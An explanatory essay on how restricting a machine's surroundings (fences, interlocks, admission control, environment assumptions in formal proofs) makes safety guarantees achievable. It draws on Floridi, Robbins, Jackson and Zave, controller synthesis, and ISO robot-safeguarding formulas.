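# Making Safety Guarantees Hold by Restricting a Machine's Environment

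## What does it mean to fit the world to a machine?

Fitting the world to a machine means pursuing safety by changing the machine's surroundings, rather than the machine itself, so that it encounters only the objects, people and events its designers planned for. Factories do this with fenced robots, cities with sealed metro tracks, and chip makers with cleanrooms. A dishwasher is a familiar example. It sprays hot water inside a shut box, and it can clean plates without recognising them because the box keeps the water in and everything else out, and because somebody has already stacked the rack. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, describes this environment as an "openable, waterproof box" structured around the machine's simple capacities. He contrasts it with a droid like C-3PO from Star Wars washing up at a sink as a person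 would.

The droid has a much harder job, because nothing limits what might turn up at a sink. Scott Robbins (2019) describes the problems in *AI and the path to envelopment*. The robot would keep meeting things nobody had prepared it for, and some of its guesses would do damage. It might scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate, and it would be working among people. The task is also vague. "Wash dishes" might include finding dirty cups around the house and putting them away afterwards, and an owner could reasonably expect the robot to sweep up broken glass as well.

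The humanoid at the sink, which served as a contrast in the 2019 argument, is now a product demonstration. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, in four minutes and without human help. The dishwasher still did the washing. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, dates the demonstration to January 27 and gives the company's count of 61 separate actions. The technology site The Decoder pointed out that there were no data on error rates, which matter most for safety. One successful run shows that a machine can do a task in one kitchen, but it is very weak evidence about how often it would drop a knife in other kitchens, with a toddler on the floor.

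Homes remain hard for robots for this reason. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) contrasts the factory line, where parts can arrive in predictable positions, with the family home, where clothes, toys, children and pets all move about. It reports that no robot can yet reliably handle a household's laundry from basket to ironing board. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that a San Francisco pilot, open to 1,000 households, already rents out humanoid cleaners at $30 an hour, but the experts it consulted expect wider adoption to take years.

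### What a guarantee covers

A safety guarantee is a proof that a machine will not cause some stated harm, or a bound on the probability that it will. Nobody can prove this about the world directly, so engineers prove it about a world model, a description, often mathematical, of how the machine's surroundings behave and respond to it. The result applies to the real machine only if certain statements about its real surroundings, called the environment assumptions, are true.

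A robot arm that can reach two metres is bolted down in the middle of a fenced area, with the fence two and a half metres away on every side. The arm cannot reach the fence and everybody is outside it, which proves that the arm never strikes anyone. If a maintenance worker climbs in to free a jammed part, each step of the proof still follows from the one before. But the premise that everybody is outside the fence is now false, so the proof no longer guarantees the worker's safety.

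A little probability shows how much damage a false premise does. Write A for "the environment assumptions hold", and suppose the analysis shows that the probability of harm, given A, is at most ε. Then

P(harm) = P(harm | A) · P(A) + P(harm | not A) · P(not A) ≤ ε + P(not A).

The model leaves out what happens when A fails, so it gives no value for P(harm | not A), and a cautious engineer has to assume it is 1. If ε is one in a million per shift and somebody is inside the fence on one shift in a thousand, the lowest probability of harm anyone can guarantee is about one in a thousand per shift. A better lock on the gate would lower that figure much more than a finer analysis of the arm.

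That calculation is optimistic because it depends on somebody having written the assumption down and measured how often it fails. People can list only the assumptions they think of, and they may not think to include that the bolts will hold the arm to the floor.

Board games are the exception. Floridi distinguishes constitutive rules, which create an activity, from constraining rules, which regulate an activity that already exists. The rules of chess are constitutive. They generate all the legal moves and nothing else, so a program that contains the rules has a complete model of the game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, could therefore learn chess without studying human games, by playing 44 million training games against itself in nine hours. The rules of football are constraining. People were kicking balls before anyone wrote the rules, which forbid some moves without determining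 the rest, and most places where machines work are much less orderly than a football pitch.

### Two remedies

When a model and the world disagree, engineers can change either one.

Engineers can enlarge the model. For a robot, that means adding how fast people walk, how far they can reach, how soon a sensor detects them, and how long the robot takes to stop. The proof then covers a worker who enters the robot's workspace, but it needs new assumptions, for instance that nobody moves faster than the stated speed and that the sensor detects dark clothing. Each assumption needs its own evidence. In an open setting, where people, objects and events that nobody listed can appear, there is no obvious point at which the model is complete.

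The other remedy is to restrict the surroundings until the smaller model is true of them. The result is a closed setting, one arranged to enforce the environment assumptions. For example, a locked gate that cuts the robot's power when opened largely enforces the assumption that nobody is inside the fence while the arm moves. The gate adds assumptions about the lock and the switch, but these are few and an inspector can test them.

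A driverless car's cameras may miss a stop sign because of mud or heavy fog. Developers can train the vision system on muddy and foggy signs, which enlarges the model. Or, as Robbins suggests, a road authority can build devices into the road that the car reads directly, so mud no longer matters. He thought in 2019 that the industry had put its effort into learning algorithms and sensors and had neglected the road.

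Floridi notes that the more sophisticated a machine's capacities are, the less its environment needs arranging. He calls a problem difficult if it demands skill and complex if it demands many steps of computation. Lacing a shoe is simple but difficult, and in 2017 the head of Adidas said that no technology existed to do it. Nike had meanwhile got rid of the lace instead of building a robot nimble enough to tie it. Its shoe uses a sensor, a motor and a system of cables to adjust its own fit. Machines cope well with complexity and badly with difficulty, so Floridi doubted that the future lay with androids doing the ironing and expected successful machines to work in places redesigned to turn difficulty into complexity.

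### Five means of restriction

The ways of closing a setting fall into five groups.

- Barriers keep people physically apart from the machine. Robbins's example is the television show Robot Wars, where machines with blades and hammers fight inside a protected arena.
- Admission control lets people or vehicles in only if they carry the right identification, tracking or equipment. A road open to driverless cars alone would be a case.
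- Standardised objects reduce the variety of things the machine has to handle. A French laundry robot folds white towels and nothing else.
- Rules for people tell them where they may go and what they may do, such as a ban on pedestrians and cyclists on a road for automated cars.
- Limits on what the machine can reach confine the machine itself. A car might be unable to drive out of the zone prepared for it.

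These measures differ a good deal in strength. A wall keeps pedestrians out more reliably than a ban, which works only on people who know about it and obey. Most real sites combine several measures, as does the fully enclosed road that Robbins imagines. That road has no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, its signs and painted lines emit signals, and its cars cannot leave.

The towel robot also shows that restricting a machine's environment may not produce a safety guarantee. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the robot, made by the startup Gobano Robotics, worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a success rate of 99.5 percent, by the company's account, at 68 percent of a human worker's throughput. Restricting the robot to one kind of object made the job feasible, but at that rate about one attempt in 200 still fails. That is acceptable for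 towels, but the success rate measures performance and is not a guarantee about harm.

### Floridi on enveloping

Floridi calls this "enveloping", a term he took from robotics. A robot's envelope, or reach envelope, is the three-dimensional space the robot can reach. For an arm on a fixed base, geometry determines the envelope, and engineers need to know it before they can decide where to put a fence. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, turned the noun into a verb, so that to envelop a machine is to shape the space around it to suit its abilities. By 2019 he had also redefined the noun as the space within which a robot can work successfully, which requires more than being able to reach it.

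Floridi argued in 2011 that customers used to buy the envelope along with the robot, as with a dishwasher or a washing machine, or companies built it inside their factories. He thought enveloping had since spread into ordinary life almost unnoticed. Much of the new enveloping consists of data. Floridi (2015), in *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, points to tags, sensors, satellites and online documents, which let software find a restaurant or translate a sentence without understanding either. Some places are easier to envelop than others. A driverless shuttle is plausible at an airport because the environment is highly controlled, but the school bus in Floridi's village has to cope with snow, country lanes and no satellite coverage.

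In a symposium on his work published by Syndicate, Floridi distinguishes enveloping, which concerns how people physically build the world, from Heidegger's "enframing", the habit of seeing the world as raw material for use. Massimo Durante, another contributor, connects enveloping to the chess example, arguing that the more a space runs on constitutive rules, the more predictable and computable behaviour in it becomes.

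Floridi gave the strong form of this idea in 2011, when he wrote that driverless vehicles were improving because the world around them had become more suitable for limited machines, not because anyone had produced real machine intelligence. A humanoid that works in a full-sized kitchen using its own cameras and touch sensors is some evidence against it, even if the company chose the kitchen. The weaker claim, that a machine of any given ability does better in surroundings arranged for it, seems to me hard to dispute.

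Enveloping in this sense is meant to make machines succeed, which is different from making them safe. Floridi's *Enveloping the World* places some pressing problems of cyber-security and financial markets inside highly enveloped environments, where all the relevant data are machine-readable and software acts on them in fractions of a second. Trading programs work well there, but their losses can spread as fast as the programs act. Floridi also worried that people would end up adapting to their machines.

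### Robbins's condition for acceptable use

Floridi describes an envelope as what a machine needs in order to succeed. Robbins keeps the concept but treats an envelope as something a machine needs before anyone should use it.

Machine learning is opaque, in that nobody can state the reasons behind a particular output. Robbins thinks it is often wrong to respond with the common demand for systems that explain themselves. A program that classifies moles as malignant or benign may be useful because it does not rely on reasons a dermatologist could articulate. It is acceptable because people know everything around the opaque part, and Robbins names five things they must know.

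Training data come first because two systems with identical code can behave very differently after learning from different examples. Skin-cancer detectors, for example, have been trained mostly on fair-skinned patients and do poorly on darker skin. Boundaries are the situations the machine can encounter. A robot vacuum cleaner works on one floor of a home, which its owner can survey in a minute, while a robot guide for blind people could end up anywhere. Inputs are the combined data from all the machine's sensors or feeds. The function is what the machine is for, and outputs are everything it can do. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs include every turn, swerve and use of the brakes.

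The five items matter most in combination. Robbins argues that if a machine's possible inputs have no limit, its outputs must be ones for which this does not matter. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could take in live camera feeds from around the world and still only output a legal Go move. A driverless car also faces endless new inputs, but its outputs can kill. So an opaque machine can be made tolerable by narrowing either what reaches it or what it can do.

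One of Robbins's examples is weaker than he suggests. Cortis is a program that analyses emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. Its worst error is to miss a cardiac arrest, and Robbins holds that the caller is then no worse off than without the program. That is true only if the human operator pays as much attention as before. An operator who trusts the program may pay less, and the five items do not include the operator's habits.

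As Robbins acknowledges, knowing the five things shows which envelope a machine needs, but somebody still has to build it. Where that is too difficult or too expensive, he concludes that using the machine would be unethical, and he applies this to the self-driving cars of his day. Elon Musk had said that opponents of autonomous cars were "killing people", arguing that the technology would save lives in the long run. Musk compares the cars with human drivers, who also kill people. Robbins denies that any such calculation removes the objection to a car that may hit a pedestrian for unknown reasons. His position is harder to hold once there is a record of accidents to compare.

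General-purpose AI fails the test, as Robbins accepts, because his requirement excludes any machine that performs many tasks, with varied outputs and unlimited inputs. In 2019 he could treat this exclusion as no loss because he thought such machines were not yet in prospect. People now use general-purpose systems every day, for work that runs from writing letters to operating computers. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI, which would check an AI's outputs with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, face a similar difficulty, since somebody has to write a world model that covers whatever those outputs can affect. Anyone who wants to keep Robbins's standard for general-purpose systems has to find parts of their work narrow enough to enclose.

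## Why is a guarantee easier to obtain in a restricted environment?

A guarantee is easier to obtain in a restricted environment because it has to hold in fewer circumstances. To prove that a machine never causes some harm, an engineer has to account for everything its environment can do. Restricting the environment leaves existing proofs valid and may make new ones possible. Several fields have developed parts of this idea. The simplest version comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should achieve.

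### The requirements formula

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate three kinds of statement. The requirement, R, describes what people want to be true in the world. The specification, S, describes how the machine behaves where it meets the world. The domain knowledge, K, describes what the world does regardless of the machine. (The 1995 paper has the letter E in place of K.) The design is adequate if

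K, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from K and S together. R concerns only the world, and the machine is a means to it. Zave later wrote that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The main requirement is that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins paid. The turnstile's computer cannot enforce this directly, because it cannot make anyone pay and receives no signal when a visitor passes through. It detects only coins and the first push on the barrier, and it can only lock and unlock the barrier.

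Two facts about the turnstile fill the gap. Every entry needs a push first, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has gone through, so entries never exceed pushes. And nobody can push a locked barrier. If the software locks the barrier whenever pushes have caught up with coins, then

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The software must also lock the turnstile after the last paid-for push and before the next visitor pushes. A hydraulic damper makes this easier by slowing the barrier, so that at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and an entry, and at least 10 more before another push. The computer therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock it, and can use some of that time to wait in case another coin makes locking unnecessary. Without the damper, the engineer would have to assume that the computer reacts faster than any visitor can push.

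Jackson and Zave took the turnstile as given and fitted the software to it. They mention other researchers, Feather, Fickas and Helm, who design the environment along with the machine, and they regard both approaches as legitimate. Restricting an environment belongs to the second approach. A builder makes K, the domain knowledge, true, instead of an engineer discovering it by studying the site. A fence stands whatever the software does, so it still counts as domain knowledge under the definition in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which covers facts that hold without the machine or in spite of it.

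The zoo proof does not cover visitors who climb over the wall, because Jackson and Zave define an entry as pushing the barrier fully home. In their lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) move the turnstile to a public park and require payment from everyone who gets in. K must now include a fence too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under, a power supply that never fails, and a coin box that never fills up.

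When domain knowledge K and specification S do not yield requirement R, Godfrey and colleagues allow three repairs: strengthening S, strengthening K or weakening R. A traffic light that never shows green in both directions does not by itself prevent collisions, since drivers may ignore it. The proof must also assume that drivers obey the law and that their cars work. Godfrey and colleagues suggest in their slides that steel walls that pop up on red, or a light that controls the cars by radio, could remove the need for these assumptions. The proof would still depend on working hardware and electricity.

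They also describe an airliner that overran a runway because an assumption in its K was false. The designers wanted to allow reverse thrust only when the aircraft was moving on the runway, and they assumed that it was moving on the runway if and only if its wheels were turning. On a wet runway the wheels skimmed over the water without turning, so the software blocked the pilot's command for reverse thrust. The software met its specification, and the specification followed from the requirement and the assumptions, so checking the logic would not have found the fault.

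### Assumptions as premises

In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer proves a statement of the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" about each part of a system, and then uses one part's guarantee to supply another part's assumption. For a fenced robot, the controller's guarantee might be that the arm strikes nobody, assuming that nobody is inside the fence. The gate's guarantee might be that nobody is inside while the arm has power, assuming that the switch works and that the gate is the only way in. Together, the two statements show that the arm strikes nobody as long as the switch and the fence work, so the engineer doesn't have to model how people walk.

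Parts often depend on each other. Suppose the gate unlocks only when the arm has stopped, and the arm moves only when the gate is locked. Proving that each part behaves correctly by assuming that the other does would be circular. Engineers usually start from a safe state and show that if both parts have behaved correctly so far, they will also do so at the next moment. Attempting this proof can expose faults. For example, if each controller acts on information that is a moment old, the gate may unlock just as the arm starts.

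*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a system built from such an "if" statement offers no guarantees once its surroundings violate the assumption. A controller can therefore meet its formal obligations and still do anything at all when somebody is inside the fence.

A machine can also satisfy a guarantee of the form "if A then B" by making the assumption A false, because logic counts the whole statement as true whenever A is false. A robot whose guarantee is "if the robot stays in the marked area, nobody gets hurt" could satisfy it by driving out of the area. Researchers therefore restrict what may count as an assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines an assumption as a nonempty set of strategies for the environment, where a strategy is a rule for what happens next given everything so far. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls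 an assumption "ensurable" if no strategy of the controller can falsify it. The assumption that a fence stays standing would not be ensurable if the robot were strong enough to push the fence over.

### How little can an engineer assume?

Every assumption takes effort to enforce, so it helps to find the weakest one that still makes the guarantee possible. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, tried to compute it. They studied synthesis, in which a program automatically constructs a system from a specification. When no system can meet the specification because the environment can always prevent it, their method looks for a restriction on the environment that would make the specification achievable.

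One example, simplified from a hardware design, has two incoming signals, "request" and "cancel", and one outgoing signal, "grant". The system must grant every request at some later step, but it must not send grant in the step right after a cancel or another grant. No system can guarantee both, because the environment can send cancel at every step, and then no request can ever be granted.

Forbidding the cancel signal would solve the problem, but the resulting system would ignore the signal. Requiring the signal to pause infinitely often is better, but it restricts the environment even when nobody has made a request. A more sensible assumption is that after each request, cancel eventually stops at the next step or later, unless a grant has already come. Otherwise, the environment could meet the assumption by stopping cancel only at the moment of the request, when the system cannot yet respond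 with a grant.

A single weakest assumption may not exist. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with a small logical example that has the same structure as a cart at a fork in a corridor, with a gate on each branch. If the cart can count on the left gate opening eventually, it can go left and wait, and likewise for the right. The assumption that one of the gates will open is weaker than either of these, but it doesn't help a cart that must choose now and cannot turn back. The site owner has to choose which gate to guarantee, and logic alone does not determine that choice.

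For the general problem, Chatterjee and colleagues treat the system and its environment as two players moving through a graph of possible situations. They first find the situations from which the specification could still be met if both players cooperated, then forbid every move by the environment that leaves this set. If the restriction may not limit the system's own moves, there is a unique smallest set of forbidden moves, and computing it takes time polynomial in the size of the graph. However, the graph can be enormous, because building it from a temporal logic formula involves two unavoidable exponential blow-ups.

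Forbidding moves is often not enough, because some specifications require certain things to keep happening. The second step therefore adds fairness conditions, which require that if a situation recurs forever, the environment must keep making particular moves from it. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Chatterjee and colleagues instead use a set that would lose the guarantee if any move were removed.

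The division between the two steps matters for physical sites. A wall can enforce an assumption that something never happens, but ensuring that an operator eventually answers a call takes staff, or a machine that answers instead. The weakest assumption may also be the wrong one to enforce, because a stronger one can be easier to enforce or check. In the hardware example, "cancel never arrives" is the crudest assumption, but cutting a wire is enough to enforce it. A fence that keeps people out all day is more restrictive than the robot's proof needs, but it is easier to check than a rule that lets people in whenever the arm is slow.

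### Variety and simple machines

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, reached a related result by counting. His law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose D disturbances can occur, the controller has R responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Any one outcome can arise from at most R disturbances, one for each response, so the D disturbances lead to at least D/R different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller needs at least D responses.

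Suppose a packing machine has four grips, each suited to just one kind of object. If 12 kinds arrive, the machine will mishandle at least eight of them. The owner can add eight grips, which corresponds to enlarging the model, or accept only the four kinds the grips suit, which corresponds to restricting the environment.

Ashby's condition that no response works for two disturbances is a strong one, and an emergency stop does not meet it. Stopping a robot arm gives the same safe result whether a worker, a cat or a falling box triggered the sensor, so one response covers many disturbances and nobody has to list them. This works only for machines that are safe when stopped, as an arm on a fixed base usually is, so it would not work for an aircraft in flight.

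A regular environment can also let a simple machine do the work of a complicated one. Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* shows this with Polly, a robot that gave tours of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. To avoid obstacles, Polly had to find which side had more free floor. The standard method matches features between images from two cameras, calculates each feature's distance, and maps the results onto the floor. This takes a lot of computing, and the laboratory's carpet looked blank from a distance, so it had no features to match.

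Horswill used the blank carpet instead. Polly's program starts at the bottom of the camera image and moves up each column of pixels until it reaches texture, which it treats as an obstacle. A taller blank strip means more free floor in that direction, so the robot turns towards the side where the strip is tallest. A cheap personal computer of the time could do this as the robot moved.

The shortcut needs assumptions, which Horswill calls habitat constraints. Objects must rest on a flat floor, so that higher in the image means farther away. They must not overhang the spot where they touch it, which allows a pyramid on its base but not one balanced on its point. The carpet must lack texture, and obstacles must have some. Horswill then defines two machines as conditionally equivalent, given a constraint C, if they behave the same in every environment that satisfies C. He starts with a general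 machine g and replaces one part at a time until he arrives at the simple machine s, recording the constraint each replacement needs. If H is the set of environments where a machine works, then

H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

In other words, the simple machine works wherever the general one does, provided that all the constraints hold.

Each constraint supports a particular shortcut, so the engineer knows what will fail when a constraint is broken. If somebody lays a patterned carpet, the texture test will fail but the distance measurement will still be sound, and the engineer could use colour instead to tell the floor from obstacles. The general machine also has hidden assumptions. Two cameras can measure a blank floor only if the program fills in the missing measurements by assuming a flat surface, which would be a bad guess at the edge of a blank cliff.

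Horswill (1993) stresses in *Polly* that the robot worked in an unmodified building, on hardware that would cost less than $10,000 to duplicate. Its habitat constraints were therefore observations about one laboratory, and a new rug could have made them false. A closed setting would have to turn these constraints into rules and make someone responsible for enforcing them. The equivalence also concerns behaviour in general and does not prove safety, although a simpler machine may be easier to prove safe.

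### Who keeps the surroundings regular?

Sometimes the machine can stabilize its environment itself. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, point out that an agent working in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities as well as exploit those it finds. A cook who takes a second to put the salt back on the same shelf each time never has to search for it. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already classified the kinds of stability an agent might impose and the trade-offs involved. Hammond, Converse and Grass returned to the subject in *The stabilization of environments* (1995), and Horswill cites their work as a way to give an agent habits that make its surroundings more stable.

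Kirsh's *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* gives a more general reason to expect such behaviour. A creature can be good at only so many tasks, so one that can rearrange its surroundings has an advantage over one that can only adapt to them.

A safety guarantee is weaker when it relies on order that the machine itself maintains, because the assumption is then no longer independent of the machine. If a warehouse robot keeps its own aisles clear and its safety proof assumes clear aisles, one fault can both leave a box in the way and send the robot into it. A separate cleaning crew would make mistakes too, but a fault in the robot's software would not cause them.

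The choice between improving the surroundings and improving the robot depends partly on cost. In *Infrastructure to support robots*, McFassel and Shell propose a mathematical model for comparing changes to a site and estimating how many robots must share a change before it pays for itself. They distinguish changes that affect what a robot perceives from changes that affect what its actions do, and improvements in precision from improvements in efficiency. In one example, robots in a care home lose accuracy and use more energy on carpet. Smooth runners would solve this, but residents could trip on them, and the runners cannot cross doorways or hallways.

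If floor markings cost $60,000 and save $4,000 of sensors on each robot, they pay for themselves at 15 robots. The safety benefit is harder to calculate, because an owner can use the benefit for something else. In McFassel and Shell's warehouse example, robots take long detours around some trucks because the trucks are hard to detect. Reflective tape would make the trucks easier to detect, and the robots would then drive between them. Their routes would be shorter, but how safe they were would depend on how well the tape worked.

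### Two worked bounds

Suppose a fenced robot's controller causes harm at a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour while nobody is inside the fence. Suppose also that the interlock fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and workers defeat it at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Adding the three rates gives a total bound on harm of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, almost all of it from workers defeating the interlock.

| Change to the system | Bound on harm per hour |
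|---|---|
| None | 1.0101 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Controller proved perfect | 1.0100 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Interlock never fails | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Defeat ten times rarer | 0.1101 × 10⁻⁵ |

A perfect proof about the controller would lower the bound by about one part in 10,000, while making defeat ten times rarer would lower it by almost 90 percent. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every defeat as an injury. If only one failure or defeat in 100 led to harm, the total would fall to about 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the controller's share would still be about one part in 10,000. The real numbers depend on how often people enter guarded areas, which has to be measured.

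The second bound concerns time. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a system with a proof of safety over n steps, relative to a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then stays safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small. With ε at one in a million and a million steps, the bound is 0.37. At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days. With ε at one in a billion, the bound for the same period is 0.999. What matters is the product of ε and n, so a machine that runs a thousand times longer needs a model a thousand times more reliable to keep the same assurance.

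The formula holds only if the error probability stays below ε at every step, whatever has happened before. If an engineer knows only each step's overall error rate, the safe bound is 1 − nε, which is zero in the first case and still 0.999 in the second. Both bounds assume that every error in the model is a disaster, though many would be harmless.

Measuring a very small ε directly is impractical. To show with 95 percent confidence that errors occur less than once in a billion steps, an engineer would need about three billion steps without an error, which would take 95 years at one step per second. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the distance without a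 failure 37 percent of the time. They also warn that the evidence may stop being valid if human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars.

Restricting the environment can make a guarantee easier to obtain by replacing one number that nobody can measure with several that people can check. A laboratory can open and close a gate switch millions of times in a few months to measure how often it fails, but nobody can run a factory for 95 years to find out how often a person will surprise a robot. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate world models by hand where the operating environment is "known or controllable", as for some aircraft controllers. They doubt that this will always be possible for AI systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy.

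For people, they suggest a world model that lists a set of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur, and a proof that covers the whole set. A larger set is more likely to include what people really do, but it makes the proof harder. Restricting the environment limits what people can do, so the engineer can use a smaller set without making it less realistic.

### What the theory leaves out

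None of this theory covers how to enforce an assumption. A proof that assumes nobody is inside the fence is the same whether the fence is two metres of steel mesh or a line of yellow paint. The type of fence changes only the probability that the assumption fails, which is an input to the theory.

The number can also change after installation. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle tested under certain conditions has to keep checking whether they still hold, and to work out how worse visibility or degraded sensors affect safety. A vehicle can watch for fog, but it is harder for a robot's controller to notice that somebody has taped down the gate switch, because it receives the same signal as when the gate is shut.

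## How does a robot cell work, with and without a fence?

A fenced robot cell keeps people out while the robot works at full speed, and stops the robot if somebody comes in. A cell without a fence lets people in and protects them by other means, such as sensors that slow the robot when somebody approaches. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, calls both "cells" because the word means any robot application with safeguards that protect people. She led the expert group behind ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots.

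The fence is the older method. CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker* explains that most industrial robots cannot sense their surroundings, so the main way to protect workers has been to keep them away from the robots.

### Inside the fence

A robot arm might lift metal castings off a conveyor and load them into a milling machine. In its technical manual, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, distinguishes three spaces around such an arm. The maximum space is everywhere the arm, its gripper or the casting could reach. The restricted space is everywhere they can still reach once the designer has fitted limiting devices, such as hard stops, including the distance the arm travels after hitting a limit. The operating space is the part the program uses.

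The fence has to enclose the restricted space. If hard stops keep the arm from swinging backwards, the owner can put the rear fence closer to the robot. The casting counts as part of the moving machine, so a factory that changes to longer castings has to recheck the fence.

Fixed panels close off most of the perimeter, and opening the interlocked gate stops the arm. Where castings pass in and out, the designer may leave a gap and put a light curtain across it, which is a row of light beams between two posts. The arm stops when something breaks a beam. Castings also break the beams, so the controller may ignore, or "mute", the curtain for part of each cycle. While muted, the curtain does not enforce the assumption that nobody is inside, so the designer needs another reason to believe it, such as a casting that fills the gap.

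Shutting the gate must not restart the arm, because somebody may still be inside. A worker must first check that the cell is empty and then press a reset button. ISO 13855, the standard on where to put safeguards, requires designers to work out how far a person inside could reach towards that button and to put it beyond that distance (ISO, 2024). OSHA describes a robot that restarted automatically when a worker wiped a dirty light sensor clean. The robot received an all-clear signal, resumed its program and struck the worker.

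Somebody still has to enter the cell with the power on to teach the arm its movements. In manual mode the arm moves at no more than 250 mm per second, and only while the programmer holds a switch on the handheld control in its middle position. Both letting go and squeezing harder stop the arm, since a frightened person may do either. An arm that takes half a second to stop from that speed travels at most 125 mm. The safety argument now depends on one trained person watching the arm and reacting in time, which is a weaker basis than an empty cell. It also depends on nobody outside switching the arm back to automatic. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the mode selector must lock in each position, for example with a key the programmer can remove.

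### How far away must the light curtain be?

Anybody can walk through a light curtain, so it has to be far enough from the arm for the arm to stop first. Suppose a person breaks a beam and the arm becomes safe T seconds later. Someone approaching at speed K covers a distance of K × T in that time. A hand may also have got some distance C past the curtain before the curtain detected it, because thin objects can slip between the beams. The distance S from the curtain to the hazard must therefore be at least

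S = K × T + C.

With a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second, half a second to stop, and 850 mm for an outstretched arm,

S = 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 mm.

This is the formula from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. The 2024 edition replaces C with a "reaching distance", D, and adds a supplement, Z, for such things as measurement error. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives it as

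S = K × T + D + Z.

The constants in the example are still valid. K is 2,000 mm per second for arm movements and 1,600 mm per second for walking, and a designer may use the lower figure if the higher one gives a distance above 500 mm, as it does here. *3D detection zone* (2026), from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), confirms 850 mm for sensors whose smallest reliably detectable object is between 55 and 120 mm. So 1,650 mm is correct only before the designer adds Z.

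DGUV applies the full formula to a camera or laser system that monitors a cylindrical space around a robot. In this example, the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and Z is 50 mm for errors in locating the person plus the size of the smallest object the sensor can detect.

| Smallest detectable object | Reaching distance | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
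| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm |

Refining the sensor's resolution from 200 to 70 mm helps little, since a whole arm can still get through undetected. At 55 mm the sensor detects the arm from the elbow upwards, so only the forearm and hand can pass it undetected. This shortens the required separation distance by 477 mm. To shorten it as much with better brakes, the robot would have to stop almost instantly.

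Each term in the formula puts a number on an assumption about the environment. T has to cover the slowest stop, and Pilz notes that anyone who measures it must use the highest of ten results. K covers only walking, because the ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling. The standard also applies only to people aged 14 and over. In half a second, somebody running at 3,000 mm per second would cover 1,500 mm, compared with 800 mm at walking speed, and could reach the arm in the first example while it was still moving. A mesh fence stops people whether they walk or run. A detection zone can also leave a gap underneath. DGUV reports a maximum gap of 200 mm for zones that only need to detect a whole body, or 300 mm if a risk assessment shows that nobody is likely to crawl through.

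### Replacing the fence

When a person and a robot work on the same part at the same bench, the assumption that nobody is inside the cell is false by design. Engineers can replace that assumption in three main ways, each with its own drawback.

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving robot from touching anyone. Sensors track people, and the robot slows down as they approach and stops before they can reach it. The guarantee now assumes that the sensors detect everyone who comes near and that nobody approaches faster than the assumed speed. The robot can still carry its full payload and even use a sharp tool, although a part that flies out of the gripper is a separate hazard. The owner loses floor space, and the robot works more slowly whenever somebody is nearby.

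When the robot is moving, the formula needs an extra term for the distance it travels towards the person before it stops. Suppose an arm moves at 1,000 mm per second, its sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and its brakes take another 0.4 seconds. It travels 100 mm before braking and 200 mm while braking, so the distance in the first example grows from 1,650 to 1,950 mm, not counting Z. At 250 mm per second, the same brakes need only 0.1 seconds. The arm then travels less than 40 mm and the person has less time to approach, so the required distance falls to about 1,210 mm, and the robot can keep working with a person 740 mm closer.

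Allowing for the worst case at every moment makes robots slow down more than they need to. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proposes a controller that accounts for a person's acceleration and lets the robot swerve within a narrow tube around its planned path. A control barrier function is a mathematical condition that every command must satisfy for the robot to stay in a safe state. The controller recovers some speed by enlarging the world model, but the safety argument then also depends on tracking the person's acceleration correctly.

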